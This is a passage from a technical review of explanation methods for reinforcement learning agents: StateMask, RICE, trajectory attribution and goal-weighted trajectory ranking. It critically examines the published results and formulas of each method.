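4. Take random actions for l steps, then let the policy finish the game.
5. Compare the final reward with the original one, and call the difference d.

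In Cheng and colleagues' version, the fidelity score is log(|d|/d_max) − log(l/L), where d_max is the largest possible difference and L is the length of the run. A higher score is better in this version, but the original has the opposite sign. If 10 random actions in a run of 200 steps change the reward by half the maximum, the score is ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.3. If the same change takes 40 random actions, the score is 0.9.

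StateMask had the highest fidelity scores in all ten games, with K set to 10, 20, 30 and 40. Cheng and colleagues also used each method to attack the agent, forcing it to take random actions at the 10% of steps the method ranked highest. The table shows the percentage-point change in the agent's win rate in four of the games.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | LazyMDP | Value-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
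| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 | −36.2 | −0.4 |
| Breakthrough | −88.7 | −6.5 | −18.9 | −18.0 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −33.3 | −22.6 | −26.3 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −70.0 | −72.0 | −77.3 |

StateMask's lead is large in Breakthrough but small in Connect 4. In StarCraft II, its lead is within the variation between repeated experiments, and all four methods cut the agent's win rate by 97 percentage points when the attack covered 30% of steps.

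The baselines differed slightly from the measures in earlier work. LazyMDP uses the difference between the best and average Q-values. Value-max uses the state value V(s), which measures how well the agent is doing rather than how much its next action matters. Cheng and colleagues attribute value-max to HIGHLIGHTS and to Huang and colleagues, but both of those earlier methods compare actions. Value-max's failure in Pong is therefore not evidence against the Q-gap.

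The fidelity test also favours StateMask because both the test and StateMask's training use random replacements. A method that correctly found where the second-best action would hurt performance could score lower. The test also uses only the longest unbroken sequence, so it leaves out most of the important moments in a drive where they occur at five separate junctions. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several sequences as an improvement.

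### Restarting training from critical states

If an importance score identifies the steps that decide a game, a developer could return the agent to those steps for more practice. Cheng and colleagues first tried this with StateMask. A half-trained Breakthrough agent's win rate rose by 69 points with StateMask, 68.4 with EDGE and 65.8 with value-max. The extra training clearly helped, but the choice of importance score made little difference.

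*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a better test of whether the scores are useful. Its method starts some training runs from the most critical state of a recent run, and the rest from the normal starting point. Starting a quarter or a half of the runs from critical states generally worked best. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it doesn't just repeat its old behavior.

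RICE uses a simpler mask network, trained to maximise the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for each masked step. This cut training time by 16.8% on average, and from about 30 hours to 25 for a driving agent. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to multiple agents and aims to overcome its limits, including the amount of computation it needs.

The simplification assumes that in every state, the agent's own action is at least as good on average as a random one. This is a strange assumption for a method meant to correct an agent's mistakes, since a bad enough mistake is worse than a random action. The simplification also brings back the objective that hid weak agents' errors in the StateMask experiments. The new network's fidelity scores were similar to StateMask's in all eight tasks, so the problem may have been small there.

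To see how much the importance scores contributed, Cheng and colleagues also ran RICE with randomly chosen states instead of critical ones. The table shows average final rewards for five of the eight tasks. For malware, the number is the percentage of altered files that got past a detector.

| Task | Before | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through traffic | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
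| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Defending a computer network | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Altering malware | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

In driving, critical states account for most of the improvement. In Hopper, random states accounted for 90 of the 104 extra points, and the remaining 14 points are smaller than the variation between repeats.

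Training only from critical states can work less well than ordinary extra training. In a separate experiment with malware, an agent trained this way evaded the detector 50.8% of the time when it started from critical states, but only 36.2% of the time from the normal start, compared with 38.8% after ordinary extra training. Training from a mixture of starting points raised the evasion rate to 58.4%, and adding the bonus for unfamiliar states raised it to 68.2%.

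These gains are evidence that the scores find useful places to practise, which is not quite the same as finding decisions that explain an outcome. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent may already act perfectly in a critical state, in which case more practice there achieves little. That state could still be the right one to show someone who asks why the agent won.

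## Tracing a decision to the training trajectories behind it

Researchers use trajectory attribution to look for the training data behind an agent's decision. They retrain the agent without some of its training trajectories and check whether the decision changes. Overriding the agent's actions can show which of them affected the outcome, but not where the agent learned to choose them.

### How a bad drive can teach a good decision

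Suppose a car learns from a log of seven drives and judges each route by the average return of the drives that took it.

| Recorded drives | Return |
|---|---|
| Five drives on the main road | −20 each |
| Ring road on a quiet evening | −15 |
| Ring road, wrong lane and a long queue | −55 |

The ring road averages −35, so the trained car takes the main road. Without the last drive, the ring road would average −15 and the car would take it instead. The decision depends on that one clumsy drive, even though the trained car would do nothing like it. The drive has the worst return, so a method that ranks complete runs by return would put it last. The five main-road drives are good examples of how the car now behaves, but removing one of them would not change the decision.

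Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, traced a simulated driving agent's decision to one experience in its training log. The agent steered left and braked in a state where, in training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead and left the road. With that experience in the log, steering left and braking had a Q-value 6.14 higher than accelerating straight ahead. Without it, accelerating straight ahead had the higher Q-value by 1.49. When Irfan and colleagues kept the experience but deleted its penalty, the agent still steered left and braked, but the margin was only 0.48.

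The agent stored its Q-values in a table, so the researchers could replay the logged updates in their original order and leave some out. The replay gives an exact result, without the randomness of retraining. They examined 47 decisions, and in 46 they found a small group of bad experiences that accounted for the agent's preference for its chosen action over a particular alternative. In 25 of the 47, removing a single experience was enough to change the choice. But many of the agent's choices were near ties, which a small edit to the log can reverse.

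### The method of Deshmukh and colleagues

An agent based on a neural network has no such table, so researchers usually have to retrain it. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, developed a way to do this for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns entirely from recorded data. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the decision. Testing every possible set would take far too many retrainings, so they group similar trajectories first:

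1. **Encode the trajectories.** A sequence model reads a trajectory of T steps and outputs one vector for each observation, action and reward. The average of these 3T vectors represents the trajectory.
2. **Cluster the vectors.** The X-means algorithm groups them and chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. **Describe each dataset.** The method adds up the vectors of all the trajectories in a dataset, divides by a constant and applies a softmax, which turns the result into positive numbers that sum to one. It does this for the full data (d) and for the data without each cluster j (dⱼ).
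4. **Retrain.** For each cluster, the researchers train a new policy πⱼ on everything else, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights as the original.
5. **Attribute the decision.** In state s, the method finds the new policies whose actions differ most from the original policy's. If several tie, it picks the cluster whose removal changed the dataset least.

In symbols, the last step is:

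K = argmaxⱼ distance(π(s), πⱼ(s))

attributed cluster = argminₖ∈K W(d, dₖ)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much weight has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method mainly on a grid world with 60 trajectories, the submarine game Seaquest with 717, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 1,000. They cut the Seaquest trajectories into 30-step pieces and the HalfCheetah ones into 25-step pieces. The clusters seemed to match behaviours such as falling into lava, refilling oxygen and taking long strides.

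In one grid cell, the agent moved down, and the method attributed this decision to a trajectory that ended in lava. In another, the agent moved right, and the method attributed this partly to trajectories far from that cell. Such distant attributions are plausible because an agent can learn the value of a move from what happens many steps later. Three of the ten clusters received all the attributions, with shares of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, which would fit a sample of only eight decisions.

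### What the Seaquest numbers show

The method worked less well in Seaquest. The table shows four of the eight clusters. The original policy's estimated return from the start of the game was 86.0.

| Removed cluster | Actions that changed | Estimated return | Change in dataset (W, scaled) | Share of decisions attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 66.7 | 1.00 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 3.0 | 0.90 | 3.2% |
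| 5 | 92.5% | 87.3 | 0.20 | 31.5% |
| 7 | 92.5% | 89.2 | 0.31 | 25.8% |

Removing any of the eight clusters changed roughly nine actions in ten, so a changed action is weak evidence of which cluster mattered. The attributions seem to have depended heavily on how much removing a cluster changed the dataset. Clusters 5 and 7, whose removal changed it least, together received 57% of the attributions. Cluster 3 received only 3%, although removing it reduced the estimated return to nearly zero.

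Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy's estimated return matches or exceeds those of the retrained policies, but removing cluster 5 or cluster 7 raised the estimate slightly. Cluster 5 includes scenes of the submarine being destroyed. The estimated return of a policy trained without those scenes might be too high, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the policy plays better.

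Deshmukh and colleagues also trained Seaquest agents with a second algorithm. Clusters 5 and 7 again received the most attributions (32.5% and 23.9%), and they took this as a sign that the method is reliable. However, both algorithms used the same data, so the dataset distances had to be identical. The published shares of changed actions are also identical to four decimal places for all eight clusters, which is very unlikely for separately trained policies and looks like a copying error.

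### Do people recognise the explanations?

Ten people who knew the grid world took part in a study. In the first task, they saw an action and picked the trajectory that best explained it. On average, 70% of their picks were trajectories that the method had chosen. In the second task, they selected every trajectory they thought was relevant. Nine people selected one of the method's two trajectories, but participants selected the other about as often as a random one.

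Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people misidentify the causes of an agent's decision 30% of the time, and that this shows the need for attribution tools. Their conclusion assumes that the method was right whenever participants disagreed with it. The study had no independent record of what had influenced the agent, so the method could equally have been wrong in those cases. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established benchmark or competing method for comparison, and they call for larger human studies.

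Two groups tried to reproduce the work. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, found the method effective, but their larger human study suggested that people find its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found that some of the original claims held only in certain environments and that the clusters were unclear outside the grid world.

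One reason may be that a long trajectory contains several behaviours. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and divide trajectories where the agent's behaviour changes. The criticism applies best to the grid world, because Deshmukh and colleagues had already split the longer trajectories, though into segments of fixed length.

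The new segments were not always easier to name. Of the 12 clusters in a grid world with lava, five had labels that mentioned exploration and two were labelled "transition stage". Rishav and colleagues say the repeated exploration clusters come from half-trained agents' data, and they acknowledge that some clusters are hard to interpret. Their method trains a policy to imitate each behaviour and attributes an action to the policy that matches it most closely. This shows which behaviour the action resembles, but not which training data led the agent to choose it.

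### Differences that come from retraining

Two neural networks trained on the same data can choose different actions because of randomness in training. Deshmukh and colleagues reduce this randomness by keeping the initial weights and settings the same. But removing even irrelevant trajectories changes which examples the network sees at each step, and small differences can grow over a long training run. If this happened in Seaquest, it could explain why so many actions changed whichever cluster was removed.

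Deshmukh and colleagues don't report two simple controls that would help. One is to retrain several policies on the full data with different random seeds and count how often their actions differ. The other is to remove the same number of trajectories at random. If either changed 90% of actions, the result for a particular cluster would mean very little.

Irfan and colleagues ran a version of the second control. Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never changed the decision, as they expected for a tabular agent. They also removed unpenalised experiences of the alternative action in the same state. This changed 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed, so the bad experiences were not always the only explanation.

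### TREX and competing objectives

TREX, by Rajapakse and colleagues, adapts the method to agents that balance several objectives. The user gives each objective a weight, and TREX measures how removing a behaviour shifts the balance between the objectives.

TREX differs from the original method in where the trajectories come from. It runs the finished agent, which Rajapakse and colleagues call the expert, and records 25 episodes of up to 500 steps for each set of weights, with 5% of actions chosen at random. It cuts the episodes into overlapping 20-step segments, encodes them with the expert's own network and clusters them. It then trains a smaller copy of the expert on all the segments, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.

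TREX can show which behaviours a copy needs to reproduce the expert's balance, but not which experiences taught the expert, because the expert never learned from these recordings. The clumsy drive on the ring road wouldn't be in the data, since the trained car no longer drives like that.

For each objective i, TREX calculates the relative loss of return when cluster c is missing:

ΔRⁱ = (Rⁱ_full copy − Rⁱ_without c) / Rⁱ_full copy

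A negative value means that the return went up. With two objectives weighted w₁ and w₂, the reward attribution score is:

RAS(c) = |w₁ΔR¹ − w₂ΔR²|

(The printed formula has ΔR¹ in both places, but the results show that the second should be ΔR².) The score is high when removing a cluster helps one objective and hurts the other. The table shows some results with equal weights.

| Robot and missing cluster | First objective | Second objective | RAS |
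|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 1,781 (speed) | 2,129 (energy saving) | – |
| HalfCheetah, cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | 0.244 |
| HalfCheetah, cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | 0.149 |
| HalfCheetah, cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | 0.197 |
| Ant, none | 1,713 (distance along x) | 1,905 (distance along y) | – |
| Ant, cluster 0 | 1,474 | 1,653 | 0.004 |

The published HalfCheetah scores leave out the weights and are twice as high as those shown here, so they can't be compared directly with the other robots' scores.

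Rajapakse and colleagues watched typical segments to check the results. HalfCheetah's cluster 0 showed small, slow hops, so it makes sense that the robot ran faster without them. Cluster 2 showed long, fast strides, and removing it slowed the robot down. Cluster 1 doesn't fit this explanation, because it also showed fast strides but removing it made the robot faster.

The Ant's cluster 0 showed quick diagonal movement, which helps with both distances. Removing it lowered one return by 14% and the other by 13%, but the cluster's score was almost zero because the balance between the two returns barely changed. Rajapakse and colleagues designed the score this way because they thought a loss on every objective might only mean that the remaining training data was poor. Judging which behaviours matter for performance therefore also requires looking at the separate returns.

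Some of these effects are no larger than the difference between the expert and its copy. For a swimming robot with equal weights, the expert scored 130 for speed and the full copy scored 100. Removing one cluster raised the copy's score to 126, closer to the expert's. Rajapakse and colleagues consider the copies good enough overall, but list this gap as a limitation and suggest improving the copying process. They also acknowledge that some clusters may contain several less frequent behaviours.

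### Cost and combined effects

The number of policies to train grows with the number of clusters, and TREX repeats the process for each set of weights. Rajapakse and colleagues use smaller networks to reduce the computation. They say the process is still computationally intensive, but that the design is necessary for detailed numerical explanations.

Removing one cluster at a time also misses combined effects. When HalfCheetah's user gave speed a weight of 75%, none of the six removals changed either return by more than 5%. Perhaps none of the behaviours mattered much, or perhaps the copy learned the same thing from the remaining clusters.

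Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, try to solve both problems. They start from the leave-one-out score, which is the performance of a policy trained on all the data minus that of a policy trained without a given trajectory. To avoid retraining for each trajectory, they choose random subsets of the data and use policy gradients to estimate how the policy trained on all the data would change if it were trained on each subset alone. They then fit a nonlinear model that predicts performance from the trajectories in a subset and can account for their combined effects.

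Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted effects with measured ones. The rank correlation was 0.41 in a grid world, against 0.37 for the best alternative, and 0.80 against 0.71 on a set of robot tasks. In an artificial problem with strong combined effects, it was 0.91 against 0.16. However, they attributed performance to whole training tasks, so their results don't show that the method can find the trajectory behind a single decision.

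Attribution is even harder when an agent collects its own data during training, because removing a trajectory changes what the agent does next and so what it later learns from. *RL-IF* (2026) estimates influence over several rounds of training and separates the effect on the policy's updates from the effect on the data it samples. Irfan and colleagues replay a fixed log, which leaves out the second effect. If their agent had stayed on the road in episode 435, it might have made the same mistake a few episodes later and learned the same lesson.

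## Ranking whole trajectories by goal-weighted importance

Trajectory attribution usually requires retraining the agent for every behaviour that researchers remove. In December 2025, F and colleagues, at IIT Madras and Ericsson Research, proposed a method that uses recorded runs and takes less computation. They score every step of every run with the agent's value estimates, then rank the runs by their average score. The top runs should show the agent at its best, and one of them becomes the starting point for counterfactual rollouts.

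The score of a step is the Q-gap multiplied by a weight:

I(s,a) = ΔQ(s) × R(s,a)

F and colleagues call the weight R a "radical term". For a trajectory τ with |τ| steps, the importance score is:

I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ ΔQ(s) × R(s,a)

F and colleagues added the weight because the Q-gap does not reflect how strongly the agent prefers its action. With Q-values of 10, 10 and −50, for example, the gap is 60 even if the policy picks the two good actions equally often. They consider such a state less critical than one where a single action is clearly the best.

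### The weights they tried

The car's junction, with Q-values of −20 and −26 and a state value of −21.5, shows how differently the weights behave. If the car takes the main road, the step scores as follows:

- Normalised advantage is (Q(s,a) − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the Q-values in that state. Here μ is −23 and σ is 3, so the weight is 1 and the step scores 6. If the car took the side streets, the step would score −6.
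- Bellman error is |Q(s,a) − (r + γQ(s′,a′))|, the difference between the agent's estimate now and its estimate one step later, with the reward in between included. If traffic builds up and the car expects another 22 minutes after the first minute, instead of 19, the weight is 3 and the step scores 18.
- Entropy-based confidence is 1 − H(π(s))/log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Low entropy gives a high weight, up to 1. Here, where the policy takes the main road three times out of four, the weight is 0.19 and the step scores 1.1.
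- Normalised value is (V(s) − V_min)/(V_max − V_min). If state values range from −40 to 0, the weight is 0.46 and the step scores 2.8.
- V-Goal is |V(s)/V(s_final)|, the state's value relative to that of the goal state. If the trip's last recorded state is one minute from the destination and has a value of −1, the weight is 21.5 and the step scores 129.

Each ranking uses only one weight, so it depends on how that weight changes from state to state, not on the size of the scores.

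The entropy-based weight measures how firmly the agent prefers its action, but V-Goal, which F and colleagues ended up recommending, does not. V-Goal also ignores the action taken, so the car would score 129 at the junction even if it turned into the side streets. Under V-Goal, a mistake can affect the run's score only through the states that follow it. Normalised advantage is the only weight that directly lowers a run's score when the agent takes a worse-than-average action.

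If the Q-values are accurate and neither the environment nor the policy is random, the Bellman error is zero at every step, even for a terrible policy, so F and colleagues are not quite right to describe it as a measure of deviation from optimality. Weighting by it moves a run up the ranking when the agent's estimates were inconsistent or something unexpected happened.

They also tried and rejected a sixth weight, the KL divergence between the policy and a reference distribution X over the actions:

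KL(π, X) = Σₐ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/X(a|s))

The idea was that a confident policy would be far from the reference distribution X. The results depended heavily on the choice of X and varied between environments, and F and colleagues found no principled way to choose it. With a uniform reference, the simplest option, the formula reduces to log|A| − H(π(s)). This is the entropy-based weight multiplied by a constant, so it would produce the same ranking. Other candidates included Gaussian and exponential distributions, the latter for agents that rarely take large actions, though it is unclear what "large" would mean for an agent that chooses between four engine commands.

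### How averaging hides a decisive moment

Without averaging, long runs would tend to rank high just because they have more steps. Wehner and colleagues average the reward per step for a similar reason when they judge how realistic a trajectory is. But averaging also makes the most important moments count for less, as these three invented drives show.

| Drive | Scores of its steps | Average | Sum | Highest |
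|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one 10, nine 1s | 1.9 | 19 | 10 |
| B | ten 2s | 2.0 | 20 | 2 |
| C | one 10, thirty-nine 1s | 1.2 | 49 | 10 |

Drive A has one decisive junction, while in drive B every choice matters a little. Drive C has the same decisive junction as A plus 30 uneventful steps on a motorway. Ranking by average score puts B first, A second and C last. Ranking by total score would put C first because of its length, then B, then A. Ranking by highest score would tie A and C for first, and is closest to how HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips.

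The highest score seems more useful for explaining why the car took this route, since someone who asks that probably wants to hear about the junction. An average is better for finding runs where the agent had to choose carefully throughout, though neither score measures how well the agent chose.

### Results in Acrobot and LunarLander

F and colleagues tested the weights on two standard control tasks. In Acrobot, the agent swings a chain of two links by turning the joint between them until the free end rises above a line. In LunarLander, it fires a main engine and two side engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and collected runs throughout training so that the data included poor and good attempts. The table shows the average length and reward of the five runs that each score ranked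 highest.

| Weight | Acrobot length | Acrobot reward | LunarLander length | LunarLander reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Q-gap alone) | 70.0 | −69.0 | 1,000.0 | 116.87 |
| Normalised advantage | 70.0 | −69.0 | 433.2 | 188.12 |
| Bellman error | 70.8 | −69.8 | 1,000.0 | 117.37 |
| Entropy-based confidence | 73.2 | −72.2 | 871.0 | 121.27 |
| Normalised value | 70.0 | −69.0 | 1,000.0 | 120.59 |
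| V-Goal | 68.8 | −67.8 | 319.2 | 207.13 |

The Acrobot results provide very little evidence that V-Goal is better than the Q-gap. According to Gymnasium's *Acrobot*, the official description of the task, every step gives a reward of −1 except the one that reaches the goal. A run of 70 steps therefore earns −69, and the two Acrobot columns measure the same thing. V-Goal's lead over the Q-gap is 1.2 steps per run, or six steps over all five runs. *PPO Agent playing Acrobot-v1*, the page of a publicly available trained agent, gives an average reward of −74.60 with a spread of 11.48, about ten times that lead. The links also start at slightly different angles and speeds each time, so some runs have an easier start than others. F and colleagues call the differences subtle but still treat them as initial evidence for V-Goal.

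In LunarLander the difference is large. V-Goal's top five runs averaged 207 points, and a run counts as a solution at 200. With the Q-gap alone and with two of the weights, the top five averaged exactly 1,000 steps, which means that all five hit the time limit. Gym's *Lunar Lander* documentation, written for an older version of the game, lists a reward of about 100 to 140 points for flying to the pad and coming to rest, plus another 100 for coming to rest. A score of 117 is therefore roughly what a lander would earn if it reached the pad but never settled, so these runs may have gone fairly well until the end.

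It makes sense that the Q-gap would rank such runs highly. Like the car on the motorway, a lander hovering just above the ground could have a large gap for hundreds of uneventful steps. A successful landing ends the run, so no more of these steps accumulate.

F and colleagues write that only V-Goal consistently found successful landings, but normalised advantage may have come close. Its averages are consistent with four landings of about 292 steps and 206 points each, plus one run that timed out with 117 points. If so, its four landings were about as good as V-Goal's five, and the timed-out run accounts for the gap between its average score of 188 and V-Goal's 207.

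The tables show no spread across training sessions, and F and colleagues don't say how many runs they ranked. SLM Lab's *Discrete Benchmark*, a public comparison of training algorithms, averages each result over four training sessions with different random seeds. Averaging over several sessions would help here too, because the five best-ranked runs from one session could easily share the same quirk. F and colleagues also chose V-Goal because it did best on these two tasks, and they report no test on a third. They didn't rank runs by the V-Goal weight alone, so it isn't clear that the Q-gap contributed anything to the LunarLander result.

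### Why not sort by return?

The experiments judge each ranking by the rewards of its top five runs. No score can do better on this measure than sorting the runs by return, which selects the five highest-return runs. F and colleagues didn't include this baseline, even though they used the returns to evaluate the rankings.

It might have done noticeably better than V-Goal. In older results from SLM Lab, PPO agents averaged 214 points in LunarLander at the end of training, and agents trained with another algorithm averaged 276. The comparison is rough because software versions and settings differ, but V-Goal's 207 points look more like the score of an ordinary run by a trained agent than the average of the best five runs from a whole training session.

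The method also uses return in its final step, when it takes the few runs ranked most important and selects the one with the best outcome, such as the highest reward or shortest length. If even one of those runs is very good, this step will find it, whichever weight was used for the ranking. A developer who only wants a good run to show could therefore skip the importance scores.

An importance score could still capture something that return misses. Suppose the car makes one trip in 18 minutes on empty roads, and another in 22 minutes through heavy traffic by choosing its turns well. The first trip has the higher return, but the second is the better example of skilful driving. A score that ranked the second trip higher would be useful, but it would look worse in F and colleagues' experiments. Luck also affects their tasks, since LunarLander gives the craft a random push at the start of each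 run. To show that V-Goal adds something, they would need a different measure of success, such as whether people who watch V-Goal's top runs predict the agent's behaviour better than people who watch the highest-return runs.

The same problem biases the comparison against the Q-gap, which does not measure success. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that states with a large Q-gap can show people what a policy does but are not necessarily states the agent should aim for. For example, a driver's narrow escape is important even if a better driver would have avoided the danger. Finding higher-reward runs therefore does not make V-Goal a better measure of importance than the Q-gap.

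### When the weight grows with distance from the goal

F and colleagues think V-Goal works because it reflects progress towards the goal, but in Acrobot it should give more weight to states farther from the goal. Without discounting, a state 70 steps from the end has a value of −69 and a state 35 steps from the end has a value of −34. Since V-Goal drops the minus signs, the earlier state gets about twice the weight. The car has the same problem, because a junction 21.5 minutes from the destination gets more than four times the weight of one five minutes away, even if a wrong turn adds six minutes at both.

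V-Goal should favour slow runs. If |V(s)| equals the number of steps left and every state has the same Q-gap, |V(s)| averages 34.5 over a 70-step run and 49.5 over a 100-step run, so V-Goal would rank the slower run higher when both have the same goal value. In Acrobot, V-Goal's top five runs were slightly shorter than the others, so differences in the Q-gaps, errors in the value estimates or chance must have outweighed this effect.

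In Acrobot, normalised value rises towards the goal, from 0 in the worst state to 1 in the best. Yet its top five trajectories were no better than those of the Q-gap alone, and in LunarLander its top five all ran out of time. If V-Goal worked because of closeness to the goal, normalised value should have helped too.

In LunarLander, state values can rise or fall on the way to the pad. *lunar_lander.py*, the game's source code by Oleg Klimov, calculates a score from the craft's distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact. The reward at each step is the change in that score, minus a small penalty for using fuel. The lander therefore collects much of its reward on the way down, and reward already collected does not count towards the value of later states.

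Suppose, ignoring fuel, that the lander earns 120 points evenly over 300 steps and then 100 for coming to rest. The state just before it comes to rest has a value of about 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, the starting state has a value of 178, so the weight falls during the descent. With a factor of 0.99, the starting value is 43, so the weight rises. F and colleagues don't report their discount factor, so it is unclear whether their weight rose or fell.

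Ignoring the sign causes another problem when values can be negative. A crash loses 100 points and a safe landing earns 100. Leaving other rewards aside, the value is −100 just before a certain crash and 100 just before a safe landing, so both states get the same weight. If the policy crashes half the time and lands safely half the time from some state, that state's value is 0 and V-Goal scores it zero. But it could be the most important state in the run, with one action leading to a crash and another to a landing.

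The denominator is also unclear. F and colleagues define it as the value of s_final, which they call the goal state, but don't say whether s_final is one fixed state or the last state of each run. If it is fixed, the denominator is the same for every run, so V-Goal would rank runs exactly as ΔQ(s) × |V(s)| does, and the goal state's value would not affect the ranking.

If each run has its own final state, the denominator can change the ranking, but not always for good reasons. No rewards follow a terminal state, so its true value is zero and the ratio is undefined. In Acrobot, this is true even one step earlier, because the step that reaches the goal has a reward of zero. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the formula usually gives a score, but that score depends on the network's error. If the estimates for the final states of two otherwise identical runs are −0.1 and −0.5,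 the first run scores five times as high.

Even an accurate ratio can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) point out in *Relative Value Learning* that only differences between values matter for control. Suppose the car gets an extra 30 points for arriving, every trip arrives and there is no discounting. All the state values before arrival rise by 30, so the best route and the Q-gap stay the same. But the junction's value becomes 8.5 and the last recorded state's becomes 29, so the V-Goal weight drops from 21.5 to 0.29. Normalised value wouldn't change, because adding 30 to V(s), V_min and V_max cancels out.

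Höftmann and colleagues train agents that learn the difference in value between two states without estimating V(s) for either. These agents performed about as well as standard PPO across 49 Atari games, but they don't produce the absolute values that V-Goal's ratio requires.

### Getting Q-values from a PPO agent

All the scores depend on the Q-gap, but PPO doesn't normally learn Q-values. Its critic, the network that estimates values during training, usually outputs one number per state, V(s). *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies*, from the popular reinforcement learning library Stable Baselines3, gives PPO's value network a single output and contrasts it with other algorithms' critics, which estimate Q(s,a). F and colleagues say they fill a table of Q-values from a trained agent's critic and divide continuous states into discrete ones, but they don't explain how they get a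 value for each action.

One option is to compute Q(s,a) by looking one step ahead. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* does this for a small version of Pac-Man, with the formula Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. A researcher puts the simulator in state s, tries each action once, and adds the reward to the critic's estimate of the next state's value. With discounting, the researcher first multiplies that estimate by γ.

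This is reasonable if the critic is accurate, but the Q-gap depends on small differences between its estimates. LunarLander runs at 50 steps per second, so firing an engine for one step changes little. Suppose two actions lead to states with true values of 120 and 119.5. If each estimate can be off by two points in either direction, the measured gap could be anything from 0 to 4.5. The maximum and minimum over four actions also tend to pick out the largest errors, so noise increases the measured Q-gap on average.

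Another option is to average the returns that followed each action in the recorded runs. This avoids relying on the critic, but the runs come from different stages of training, so the averages would mix the results of many policies. Most of the table would also be empty, because the runs would reach only a small share of the possible states. LunarLander describes a state with six continuous numbers and two yes-or-no values, so dividing each continuous number into ten intervals gives four million possible states, each with four actions. Coarser intervals would fill more of the table but would group together states that need different actions, such as a gentle descent and a slightly too fast one.

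The meaning of a Q-gap also depends on which agent's values are used. If they come from the trained agent, a high Q-gap in a run from early in training means that the choice would matter a lot if the trained agent took over afterwards. The choice may not have mattered for the less skilled agent that was flying at the time, since it might have crashed anyway.

### Ranking the runs of a finished agent

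F and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less informative when all the runs come from a fully trained agent, because most of those runs are nearly identical in quality. This is a serious limitation, since people usually want explanations of an agent that is ready for use. If a car takes between 20 and 21 minutes on every trip, its passengers will learn little from the highest-ranked trip that they couldn't learn from any other.

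The method works best on data from throughout training, but those data come from many versions of the agent. The top-ranked run shows what one version did on one occasion, and the final version might act differently in the same states. The run is therefore a doubtful basis for explaining the agent's choice of path unless the final policy would take the same one. This would be easy to check in a simulator by starting the final agent from the same state, with the same random events, and comparing its actions with those in the recorded run.

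For finished agents, F and colleagues suggest looking for the few most critical states within a single run and testing alternatives only there. That would avoid both near-identical runs and the dilution caused by averaging. But it would still need an importance score for each state, and V-Goal would be a risky choice because it can score a state as zero when the agent is equally likely to land or crash from it.

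## Testing the top-ranked trajectory with counterfactual rollouts

F and colleagues test the run they selected, because a high importance score doesn't show that the agent chose well. They make the agent leave the run at each state in turn and compare the results with the original. Every alternative to V-Goal's run was worse on their main measures, and they conclude that the agent followed the optimal path. Their rollouts support a narrower claim at best, because the results also depend on how the agent behaves after leaving the path and on how lucky the original run was.

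### One forced action at every state

At each state in the run, F and colleagues replace the original action with another and let the policy finish, so a 69-step Acrobot run produces at least 69 alternatives. They don't specify which action they use when several are available, and they don't mention repeating any rollout.

The abstract describes rollouts from "critical states", but the procedure branches at every state. The paper leaves identifying the critical ones to future work. It therefore uses the importance scores to choose which trajectory to test, but not which states to branch from.

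They tested one run chosen with V-Goal and one chosen with the Q-gap alone in each task.

| Task and measure | Alternatives to V-Goal's run | Alternatives to the Q-gap's run |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, length | All longer | Several shorter |
| LunarLander, reward | All lower | Some higher |
| LunarLander, length | Mostly longer | Mostly shorter |

In Acrobot, a longer run is always worse. Length is harder to interpret in LunarLander because a crash also ends the run early, so reward is the better measure.

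The Acrobot result is surprisingly clean. Near the end of a run, the links are already swinging upwards, and the tip would probably cross the line at the same moment whichever way the joint turned for a single step, so some of the alternatives that branch off there should be exactly as long as the original. F and colleagues don't break the results down by position in the run, so it is hard to tell what happened there.

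They take the better alternatives to the run ranked first by Q-gap as a sign that this run was a poor choice and makes for a confusing or incorrect explanation. But a developer may learn more from such a run. If forcing a different action at step 40, for example, reliably gives a better result, the developer has found one of the agent's mistakes.

### What the difference measures

Suppose the original run reaches state s, takes action a and earns a return of G from there on. A rollout from s forces action a′ instead and earns G′. The two runs are identical before s, so the earlier rewards cancel out. If the same policy makes all the later choices in both, the definition of the Q-value gives:

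E[G − G′] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

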